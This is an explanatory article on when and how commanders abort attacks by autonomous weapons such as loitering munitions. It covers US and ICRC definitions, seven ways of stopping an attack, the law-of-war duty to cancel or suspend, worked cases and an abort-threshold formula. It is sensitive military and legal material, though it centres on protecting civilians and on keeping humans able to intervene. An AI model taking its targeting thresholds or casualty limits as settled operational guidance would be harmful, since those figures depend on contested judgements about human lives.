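# Aborting autonomous weapon operations: when commanders should call off a system and how it is done

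## Autonomous weapons and the ways an attack can be stopped

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some radar-hunting drones work this way, as do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Minutes or hours can pass between activation and strike, and the facts behind the decision to attack may change in that time. Someone may then have to abort the attack, which means stopping it after activation and before it takes effect. Whether anyone can do so depends on the design of the weapon, the time left, the communications link and how well the person in charge understands what is happening.

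A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area, then dives onto a target and destroys itself. A commander might use one to knock out an enemy's air defences in open country where her reconnaissance has found radars and no civilians. Her staff load the munition with a target profile, the stored description that triggers a strike when the sensors match it. In this case, the profile is the signal of one type of air-defence radar. An operator launches the drone and follows it on a screen. An hour later, a civilian van drives into the area and stops beside a radar that has just begun to transmit. The munition's sensor measures radio signals, so the van doesn't affect its behaviour. But the operator can see the van on video from a second drone, and the commander approved the attack on the understanding that no civilians would be there.

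Such an attack has five stages: planning, activation, search, selection and strike. During planning, the commander sets the target profile, area and time limit, and weighs the expected harm. Once activated, the weapon can strike without further human input. During the search, the drone circles while its sensor sweeps for signals. Selection occurs when a signal matches the profile and the software fixes on its source. People carry out the planning and activation, and the remaining stages run automatically unless someone intervenes.

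### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can stop while they operate, because they still select and strike targets without a person's approval. The wording quoted here is from the 2023 text. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

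The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose work led to the Geneva Conventions, starts from the same core idea. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (December 2025 version) adds the mechanism. After a person activates the weapon, information from its surroundings triggers the force. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and software compares the readings with a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose the particular object that will set off the strike, and probably does not know exactly where or when the strike will happen. A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines that go off when a vehicle passes over them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive excludes mines.

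The Department of Defense defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The drone in the example is autonomous because it has orders to strike any radar of a certain type, which is a class of targets. The same drone would be semi-autonomous on a flight where the operator had selected one particular radar for it to strike.

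A weapon can cross this boundary during an operation without any change to its hardware or orders, which matters to anyone who might have to abort. Just Security's July 2026 commentary *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether a human has still selected the targets, and the directive does not resolve the question.

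Weapons that merely home in on a target are also semi-autonomous. The operator of a "fire and forget" missile chooses the target, and the missile's seeker guides it there, sometimes locking on only after launch. The Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's field when it switches on. The ICRC likewise does not class weapons as autonomous if their only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. For example, an older version of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target on its own after losing its data link, but its operator had picked that target and flown the munition most of the way.

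The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision support systems, the software that recommends targets. Such a system may sift images and propose a building to strike, but a person decides whether to attack it and with what weapon. These systems can still shape an attack long before a weapon is launched. Just Security cites the war in Iran, where AI has been used to automate or advise on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

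Much of the debate uses different terms, based on a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the target, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can strike without approval but the person watches and can intervene, as with an operator-supervised weapon. "Out of the loop" usually means that nobody approves the target and nobody can intervene. Russia's V2U may be an example. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after it appeared in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

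The labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the person in the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The drone's specifications would not settle the dispute, because it can operate autonomously or under an operator's control.

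### Seven ways to stop an attack

"Calling off" a strike can refer to several different acts, which leave the weapon in different states. The table applies each act to the radar attack.

| Act | What it does | In the radar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not launching | Ends the attack before activation | Reconnaissance spots the van in time and the commander keeps the drone on the ground |
| Suspending | Halts the attack until the facts are clear | The operator holds the drone in its circle until the van has driven on |
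| Cancelling | Ends the attack for good | The van has broken down beside the radar, and the commander calls the drone home |
| Overriding | Replaces the machine's decision in one engagement | The operator rejects this radar and lets the drone search for others |
| Diverting | Sends a weapon already in flight somewhere else | The drone is diving, and the operator steers it into an empty field |
| Deactivating | Switches off the weapon's ability to strike at all | The drone has twice fixed on the wrong kind of signal, and the operator disables its strike function |
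| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The weapon destroys itself or makes itself harmless, with no operator involved | The link has failed, the time limit expires and the drone blows itself up in the air |

All of these except the first are aborts, because they happen after the system has been activated. Activation also matters legally to the ICRC, which holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the system, rather than when the system finds a target. In this view, a commander whose drone has been circling for an hour is already conducting an attack, even if no radar has started transmitting yet. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

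The law of war refers to two ways of stopping an attack, suspending it and cancelling it. An operator can suspend a loitering munition's attack by making it wait, for as long as its fuel or battery lasts. A shell cannot wait once fired, so the crew of an automatic gun can suspend an attack only by withholding the next burst. The best-established examples of autonomous weapons whose attacks can be stopped are close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships and bases, and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. The ICRC reports that militaries have for several years used supervised versions of both, in which a person can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

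An override suits a weapon that is working properly but has selected one wrong target, while deactivation is for a weapon that its operator no longer trusts. The more dangerous mistake is to override a weapon that should be deactivated, because it can still select another target and may repeat the error if the fault lay in the target profile or the sensor. The Department of Defense provides for both. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails, and it separately requires clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

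The directive also requires the weapon itself to end an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A clock and a position fix are enough to enforce the time and area limits, but they would not detect the van. A civilian vehicle could trigger this safeguard only if the designers had given the drone a sensor that detects vehicles and a rule for what to do about them.

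Unlike the other methods, diversion may still end with the warhead exploding, but in a different place. The operator therefore needs a munition that can still be steered and a safe place to send it. Neither the US directive nor the ICRC paper lists diversion as a separate option, though it may be the only one left when a weapon is in its final dive.

Self-destruction and self-neutralisation have the longest legal history, because the problem first arose with mines. States agreed in 1907 that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the people who laid them lose control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions and each can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC wants a similar rule for autonomous weapons that no one can supervise and stop in time, requiring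 an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, backed by a feature that ends the weapon's autonomous function when it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. Such a mechanism limits how long the danger lasts but does little to protect civilians who arrive before it takes effect.

### Present practice and where it is heading

The uses of autonomous weapons that the ICRC describes are narrower than the definitions would allow. Militaries typically use these weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of them only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many of the systems are fixed in place. In the body of its paper, the ICRC says that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene, but in the summary it says only that this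 is "often" the case. The main exception is mines, which armies have used with far less restraint.

The paper gives no counts of systems or list of armed forces to support this account, and it does not state what share of the weapons is defensive, although the supervised systems it singles out are. The account also helps the ICRC's case for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others, because the ICRC argues that several of the proposed limits merely write down what militaries already do. American policy is consistent with the account in treating supervised defensive systems as routine. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles and strike equipment rather than people. A new autonomous weapon for lethal use that does not meet those conditions needs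 the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need.

That pattern makes aborting comparatively simple in one respect, because a gun on a warship's deck stays near its crew and few civilians are likely to come between it and an incoming missile. The ICRC is worried about trends that remove these advantages: the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and militaries' interest in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations, including "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions. Circumstances are more likely to change after activation when a weapon roams a larger area for longer, and the risk is greatest in and near towns.

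Israel's Harpy loitering munition could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the US definition. The scale of investment has changed since then. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum that calls for a pathway to it by 1 October 2027. The same article reports US Army guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and missiles, and of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. These plans do not establish that anyone will use the weapons without supervision.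 Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not.

### The three basic rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law (the law of war) govern an attack with any weapon. The ICRC holds that people must apply these rules and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar meets this test by its nature. A civilian van meets it only while, for example, the enemy is using it to carry troops.

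Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The radar remains a lawful target with the van parked beside it, but the commander assessed proportionality for a radar in an empty field, and that assessment no longer holds.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The duty covers checking the target and choosing the weapon. It continues after the weapon is activated, and includes cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to breach either of the other two rules.

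## When the law requires an attack to be called off

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take to protect civilians. Most of them concern planning and the choice of weapons. Paragraph 2(b) covers the case in which the facts turn out to differ from what the planners assumed. The attacker must then call off the attack, by cancelling or suspending it, once any of three facts "becomes apparent":

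- the target is not a military objective;
- the target has special protection, as hospitals and some cultural sites do; or
- the civilian deaths, injuries or damage to be expected would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.

In the earlier example of the civilian van, the rule applies only under the third of these, if the expected harm to the people inside has become excessive.

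The ICRC's 1973 draft of the treaty gave the people who launch an attack separate duties from those who plan it. Sari (2026) reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it did so because earlier observations may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed greatly since the planning. An autonomous weapon can lengthen the time between planning and attack from minutes to hours.

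Customary international law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and the ICRC lists a similar duty as Rule 19 of its study of that law. Parties to a conflict must do "everything feasible" to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. Unlike Article 57(2)(b), Rule 19 does not mention special protection, though other customary rules forbid attacks on hospitals and similar places. The word "feasible" does not appear in Article 57(2)(b), which, read literally, requires the attack to stop once it is apparent that a ground for calling it off exists, however hard it is to stop.

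Article 57(2)(b) and Rule 19 probably require the same thing in practice. Nobody can recall a shell in flight, so a duty to do so would be pointless. When states negotiated the related duty to verify targets, the United Kingdom objected that a duty to "ensure" correct identification would be unrealistically absolute, and the conference agreed to require only what is feasible. The ICRC cites the two rules together as the source of a single duty to do everything feasible.

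The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not ratified the Protocol. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) treat Article 57 as customary law, which would bind these states anyway. They include the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. Both taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity. Israel's Supreme Court has also required thorough verification before an attack on a civilian who is said to be taking part in the fighting.

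The American position differs more clearly on timing. In a 2019 submission to United Nations talks, the United States argued that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2023). If so, a drone that has circled for an hour without finding a radar may not have begun an attack, and there is nothing yet to cancel. The ICRC dates the attack from activation and would apply the duty for the whole hour. Other rules narrow the gap, because the law also forbids launching an attack that would cause excessive harm and requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations. But if the attack begins only when the drone fixes on a radar, the American view has the problem that no person decides at that moment whether to launch it.

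Separately, Article 41 of the Protocol and customary Rule 47 forbid attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, which includes people who are surrendering and those left defenceless by wounds or sickness. Article 57(2)(b) does not mention such people, but the ban on attacking them applies at every moment, so an attacker who learns that the people under attack have surrendered must stop if that is still possible.

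### What counts as apparent

The Protocol does not specify who must notice the change. By analogy with other rules, a fact is "apparent" when a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have recognised it, using the information that the attacker had or should have gathered. Limiting the term to what somebody involved in the attack actually knew would reward a force for avoiding information. The ICRC holds that commanders must do everything feasible to obtain information, decide on the basis of all that is reasonably available to them, and keep collecting and analysing it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The United Kingdom adopted a similar standard of reasonably available information when it ratified the Protocol. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, given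 the information available, that an object was serving a military purpose.

This makes unread sensor data a problem for the attacker. Suppose the radar-hunting drone's camera records the van and nobody looks at the pictures. If the video reached a screen in the control room, the information was available, and the failure lies with whoever left the screen unwatched. It is harder to say whether the information was available if the drone stored the video on board and never transmitted it. Schmitt and Thurnher offer a rule of thumb for doubtful targets that would count even this video. They ask whether a reasonable human attacker would open fire with all the information available to the weapon from its sensors and other sources. They did not write this test for the word "apparent", but it can easily be applied to it.

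The ICRC would probably reach a similar result for a different reason. It holds that only people can make the legal assessment, so nothing can become apparent to them from a picture that no person has seen. The fault would lie in the decision to launch a weapon that could record civilians but neither react to them nor alert anyone. Under both approaches, it is a poor defence to say that nobody looked at the data.

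"Apparent" also implies a degree of certainty. States disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack from starting. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which critics consider unrealistic in war. In the military manuals that Sari surveys, the United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, while Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level, because the right level depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

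The cancellation rule seems to require less of an attacker than these standards do, since suspicion alone does not make a fact apparent. However, the duty to verify the target continues during the attack, and new doubts can require another check. Suspending the attack allows time for this. The operator of a loitering munition can keep it circling while checking the target, though this uses some fuel and the target may be lost.

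### Who has to act

Paragraph 2(a) of Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must comply. Switzerland and Austria argued at the treaty conference that the duties in Article 57(2) could realistically apply only to high command. Switzerland recorded this view in a reservation when it ratified the treaty, but withdrew the reservation in 2005. Under the British military manual, anyone with any discretion in how to carry out an attack is responsible for precautions, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Sari considers the British position the better view and the dominant one among states today.

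By that test, an operator who can stop a drone and the commander who ordered the attack each bear part of the duty, and a planner who learns that the target profile is wrong may bear part of it too. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement among states and legal experts that several people may share the duty to take precautions. The United States describes it as a task for the whole chain of command, in which one officer may decide whether a precaution is feasible and a separate unit may carry it out. Schmitt and Thurnher note that other participants remain responsible for their own compliance even when a commander has made the decision, and that they must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

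What people know affects which decisions they can make alone. An operator who sees that a truck identified as military is actually an ambulance knows enough to stop the attack. If she sees civilians near a genuine target, she may not know whether the harm would be excessive, because that depends on the target's value to the wider operation. Suspending the attack gives her time to ask the commander.

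The operator can do little if the weapon acts faster than she can follow. A ship's automatic gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, and no one can review each burst in that time. Schmitt and Thurnher judge feasibility by reasonableness, so the law requires an attacker to accept more risk to spare civilians only if a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would do so. A captain therefore need not delay firing for an officer to study the radar picture if the missile would hit the ship in the meantime.

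But an attacker can sometimes choose a slower weapon. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse failing to take a precaution, including one that would have been feasible with a different weapon. It gives the example of a system that selects and strikes targets too quickly for anyone to intervene. If another weapon could have done the job and left time to intervene, the attacker may have had to use it. The captain facing the missile has no such alternative, but a commander attacking a parked radar may well have one.

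### Weapons that cannot be recalled

The same reasoning supports a more general argument about weapons that nobody can stop after activation:

1. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack lasts until the weapon strikes.
2. An attacker can perform that duty only if someone can notice a relevant change and intervene in time.
3. The law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
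4. In the attack being planned, a weapon that allows intervention is available and would achieve the same result without undue military cost.
5. Choosing a weapon that cannot be recalled may therefore breach the duty to take precautions.

The claim that the duty lasts until the strike is well supported. The ICRC argues that if advance instructions were enough, the law would not need to require attackers to call off attacks later. Drawing on several military manuals, Sari finds that the duty to verify targets is also continuous. The British manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out. The Danish and Norwegian manuals add that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the verification.

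The ICRC says that the duty to take precautions "may in some circumstances" require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention and deactivation over one that does not, or to choose a weapon that is not autonomous at all. A self-deactivation feature can be a reason to prefer one autonomous weapon to another, but it does not in itself satisfy the duty. A timer, for instance, does not protect civilians who arrive before it runs out.

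Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, accept much of this argument. They hold that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if it would be expected to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, provided that the human-controlled weapon is at least as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator. On this test, the ability to recall a weapon matters only because it tends to reduce expected harm. If a recallable drone with a poor camera would be expected to injure two civilians, and an unrecallable one with better sensors would be expected to injure none, their reasoning would favour the second drone. This is consistent with the argument above, whose third premise also aims at less harm, but it means that being recallable does not by itself make a weapon legally preferable.

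Experts at a workshop that Bruun and colleagues convened in Stockholm in November 2022 disagreed about whether the duty to call off an attack also governs how weapons are developed. Some argued that states developing autonomous weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel or suspend an attack. Others saw a fail-safe as only a characteristic that a commander should consider when choosing between weapons, and accepted that a weapon that precludes intervention may still be lawful in limited circumstances. The workshop kept speakers anonymous, so it is impossible to tell which governments, if any, supported each view. The argument here requires only that the possibility of intervention be relevant to a commander's choice, and both camps treated it as relevant.

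The law does not ban weapons simply because they cannot be recalled. Armies have always used such weapons, including shells and many missiles that are beyond control once fired. However, if a gun and a steerable missile would serve equally well, and the missile would better protect civilians, the attacker may have to use the missile. Autonomous weapons also tend to leave more time for circumstances to change after launch. Sari cites an estimate that the radar-hunting Israeli Harpy can search for two and a half hours, which is 300 times as long as the flight of a shell that lands after 30 seconds. The person firing the shell has also chosen where it will land, whereas the Harpy's user does not know which radar it will strike.

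Schmitt and Thurnher see time as critical. Operators generally cannot adjust the limits they have set once the weapon is launched or out of contact. The longer it then operates, the greater the risk of results the commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable the decision to use it. Schmitt and Thurnher mention that planners study daily routines in a target area to predict when civilians will be absent. Those routines change, and a weapon programmed with last week's pattern would not detect the change.

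A more technical objection is that feasibility must be judged by the means in use. If the drone has no communications link, recalling it is not feasible, and an operator who watches it strike has broken no rule. That may well be true of the operator, but the duty to take precautions in choosing weapons applied earlier, when the commander selected the drone. Otherwise an attacker could escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons without communications links. Military considerations still count in the commander's favour. An enemy may jam the link or shoot down the aircraft needed to relay it, so a commander can reasonably question how much protection the link would provide.

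The objection that affects the argument most is to its second premise, because a person may not need to notice the change if the machine can. According to the account Sari draws on, the Harpy already breaks off its attack automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. In the United Nations talks, Germany argued that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary. Other states read the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as requiring human involvement while force is being applied.

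Sari supports the German side with an argument about verification. The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will strike, so knowing that radars in general are military objectives is not enough. But a Harpy has not yet found a particular radar when a person activates it. The user can define the class of lawful targets, but only the weapon can determine that a given signal comes from a member of that class. If the law reserved every part of this task to humans, no autonomous weapon could comply with it. The ICRC does not claim that none can comply, so Sari concludes that it must accept that humans can delegate some legal assessments to a machine.

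The ICRC would restrict the weapon so tightly that a person can assess every possible strike in advance. This works well for warships in an empty stretch of sea. A warship is a military objective by nature and will remain one, so approving the class comes close to approving each member. The approach works badly for trucks, which armies borrow and later return to civilian use. Sari's point about the individual target is sound but, as he accepts, it leaves open whether a particular machine can do the verification. If people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. He makes an exception where their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage would be lost.

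The second premise should therefore read "someone or something". The argument still has force, because a machine can react only to changes that its sensors detect and its software recognises. The Harpy-like drone in the radar attack would detect that the radar had gone silent but would not detect the van. A commander who chose it over an equally effective drone with a camera and a working link would find that choice hard to defend.

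### A truck, a crew and a bus

A delivery truck requisitioned by an army is a military objective, because of its use, while it carries soldiers to the front. In the ICRC's view, it stops being one when they get out. Suppose the enemy launches a loitering munition with a target profile based on the truck's shape, and 20 minutes later the soldiers climb out and the driver heads home. On that view, an operator who saw the soldiers leave would have to cancel the attack.

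The munition would not help, since an empty truck has the same shape as a full one. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a more ambitious system modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what types of target look like. The Harpy recognises its target by the radar emission that makes it a target, while the other system relies on appearance, which is only a proxy for the facts that matter legally. Once the soldiers get out of the truck, its appearance is no longer any guide to those facts.

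The decision would be harder if the truck turned round to collect another load of soldiers. The attack might still be lawful, because an object's intended future use can make it a military objective, but the attacker would need evidence of the enemy's plans. The Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. Schmitt and Thurnher report disagreement over whether that presumption is also customary law, which matters for the United States. They think a reasonable attacker would have to resolve the doubt in much the same way even if it is not. The sensible course is to suspend the attack and follow the truck to see where it goes.

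In the second case, a munition is approaching a tank when the hatch opens and one of the crew waves a white cloth. If the crew are surrendering, nobody may attack them, although their tank remains a military objective by nature. An attacker who has recognised the surrender cannot treat the tank as a separate target while they are still inside, because destroying it would kill them. The law is less clear if they leave the tank and walk away with their hands up. The tank is still a lawful target, and the Protocol's proportionality rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so its wording does not cover captured or surrendering soldiers standing nearby. Suspending the strike until they are a safe distance away would avoid the problem with little disadvantage to the attacker.

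Recognising a surrender may be the harder part. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada see it as a wish to negotiate. An operator might therefore need to see more than a white flag to recognise a surrender. Software would have greater difficulty, since a soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may move in much the same way as one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers are no easier to classify, because they may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

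The ICRC argues that using weapons that target people and cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may, depending on the circumstances, amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It considers this most likely if an army uses such weapons in swarms or otherwise on a large scale. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the law protects those who have surrendered, but they see this as a limit on how commanders may use autonomous weapons, not a reason to outlaw them. In the case of the tank, both positions imply that if enemy soldiers may try to surrender, someone who can understand them and stop the attack should be watching.

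In the last case, a bus carrying 30 civilians stops within the blast area of a strike on an air-defence radar. As with the van, the radar is still a lawful target, and the commander has to weigh the harm now expected against the advantage of destroying it at that moment. If the radar is one of several and nothing depends on destroying it that day, killing 30 people would almost certainly be excessive. The judgement is harder if the radar protects an important part of the enemy's air defences and friendly aircraft are minutes away. The ICRC accepts that a commander may judge the value of each strike on a radar in light of the wider air attack.

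Even if the civilian harm would not be excessive, the law still requires the commander to take feasible steps to minimise it. If the bus is likely to leave in two minutes and the drone has fuel for 20, waiting is an easy precaution. A commander who strikes at once would need a reason not to wait, such as the approaching aircraft.

Programmers could try to handle this in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine a weapon with a preset limit on civilian casualties, and suggest that one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be a reasonable limit in intense fighting. A weapon with that limit would hold its fire near the bus if its sensors could detect the bus and it could estimate the number of people aboard. But the limit would still be based on the target's value when a person last set it. Sari describes a simpler weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. It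 would not have to judge proportionality, but it would be much less useful, and in few places could it avoid every civilian building or vehicle.

Proportionality depends on the civilian harm an attacker could reasonably expect, so hitting civilians does not by itself make an attack unlawful. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills 15. The attack remains lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive. Bruun and colleagues report an apparent consensus that an incident is not a violation if it resulted from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the attacking side had taken proper care, though states have not agreed on how much care is required.

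If a bus comes round a corner one second before impact, nobody may therefore be legally at fault. But the ICRC requires commanders to consider all reasonably foreseeable changes throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, and a bus that passes the radar every day at noon is easily foreseeable. A commander who sends a drone that cannot be recalled to search that road from 11:30 to 12:30 makes the legally relevant mistake at launch.

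## Military reasons to abort, and who sets the criteria

Commanders may also stop a lawful attack because it could kill friendly troops, waste a scarce weapon, break a ceasefire or widen a war. Before an operation, they therefore set abort criteria, the conditions that require an attack to stop. An operator then does not have to decide under pressure whether a worry is serious enough to act on.

### Grounds beyond legal duty

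The most familiar reason to abort is that friendly forces are present. In the radar attack, a friendly patrol might drive up to capture the radar's crew while the munition is circling. The munition would not react to them, so the operator would have to suspend the attack until the patrol had left. Air-defence crews face the same danger with friendly aircraft. The Patriot missile system and the Aegis system on American warships can both select and engage targets automatically during heavy raids. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security, both systems can quickly revert to human control. This matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

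Doubt about a target's identity can justify aborting an attack even when it is too small to make the attack unlawful. Suppose a signal matches the stored profile but comes from the edge of a civilian airport, where a weather radar might produce something similar. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy's research office, lists 565 questions for people who buy or use autonomous systems. Two of them are whether the system can withhold force when its confidence in an identification falls below a minimum set by the commander, and whether it can direct other sensors to take a second look. The questions are drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and form a proposed checklist that the study urged the Pentagon to adopt in its doctrine.

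A weapon that operates outside its set time or area may strike somewhere nobody has checked. This risk helped end the American programme for the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. CNAS reports that it passed its tests, but that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

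The weapon may also behave in ways its testers never saw. Suppose the radar-hunting drone passed its trials over desert, and on its first flight near a city it starts turning towards mobile-phone masts. It hasn't struck anything yet, but the commander can no longer use the trial results to predict what it will do next. CNAS proposes that commanders must take appropriate action when there is evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected. The Department of Defense also requires its AI systems to have the ability to "disengage or deactivate" if they show unintended behaviour. The operator should deactivate the drone, and the commander may have to ground every other drone with the same software.

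Suspected interference calls for similar caution, because the enemy may be steering the weapon. If the drone's reported position jumps three kilometres in a second, someone may be feeding it false navigation signals, and it may no longer be able to stay inside its search area. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can detect an attempt to seize control of it and warn the operator. An operator with other reasons for suspicion shouldn't wait for that warning, since a successful intruder might suppress it.

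Sometimes the mission changes even though the weapon and the target are as expected. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a drone launched at 11:20 with two hours of fuel could break it. An attack can also lose its purpose without any political decision. If a target radar's only function was to guide a missile battery that another aircraft has just destroyed, there may be little reason to strike the radar.

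A commander may also spare a lawful target to avoid escalation. After launch, intelligence might show that the radar also feeds the enemy's nuclear early-warning system, or that technicians from a third country operate it. Destroying it could make the enemy fear a nuclear strike, or bring the third country into the war. The system's operator would rarely know this, so the order to stop would have to come from a headquarters with wider intelligence.

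### What a wrong abort costs

Stopping too readily also does harm. A radar that the drone spares today may guide a missile into a friendly aircraft tomorrow. A simple calculation shows how much doubt should be enough to stop. Let *H* be the harm of striking a wrong target, *V* the loss from sparing a right one, and *p* the probability that the target is wrong. The expected cost of striking is *pH*, and the expected cost of aborting is (1 − *p*)*V*. Aborting is better when

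*pH* > (1 − *p*)*V*, or equivalently *p* > *V*/(*V* + *H*).

Suppose a commander judges that hitting a civilian truck would be nine times as bad as letting a military one escape. Then *H* = 9*V*, and the operator should abort once the probability of error exceeds 10%. For a ship's captain facing what looks like an incoming missile, losing the ship might be four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake. Then *V* = 4*H* and the threshold is 80%, so the captain should fire even if the object is probably not a missile, as long as the probability of error stays below that threshold.

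These results depend heavily on the values people put in. If the commander thought hitting the civilian truck was only four times as bad, the threshold would double to 20%. The calculation also covers the ceasefire. Once the fighting is supposed to have stopped, sparing a right target does no harm, so *V* and the threshold both fall to zero. The operator should then abort however certain the identification is.

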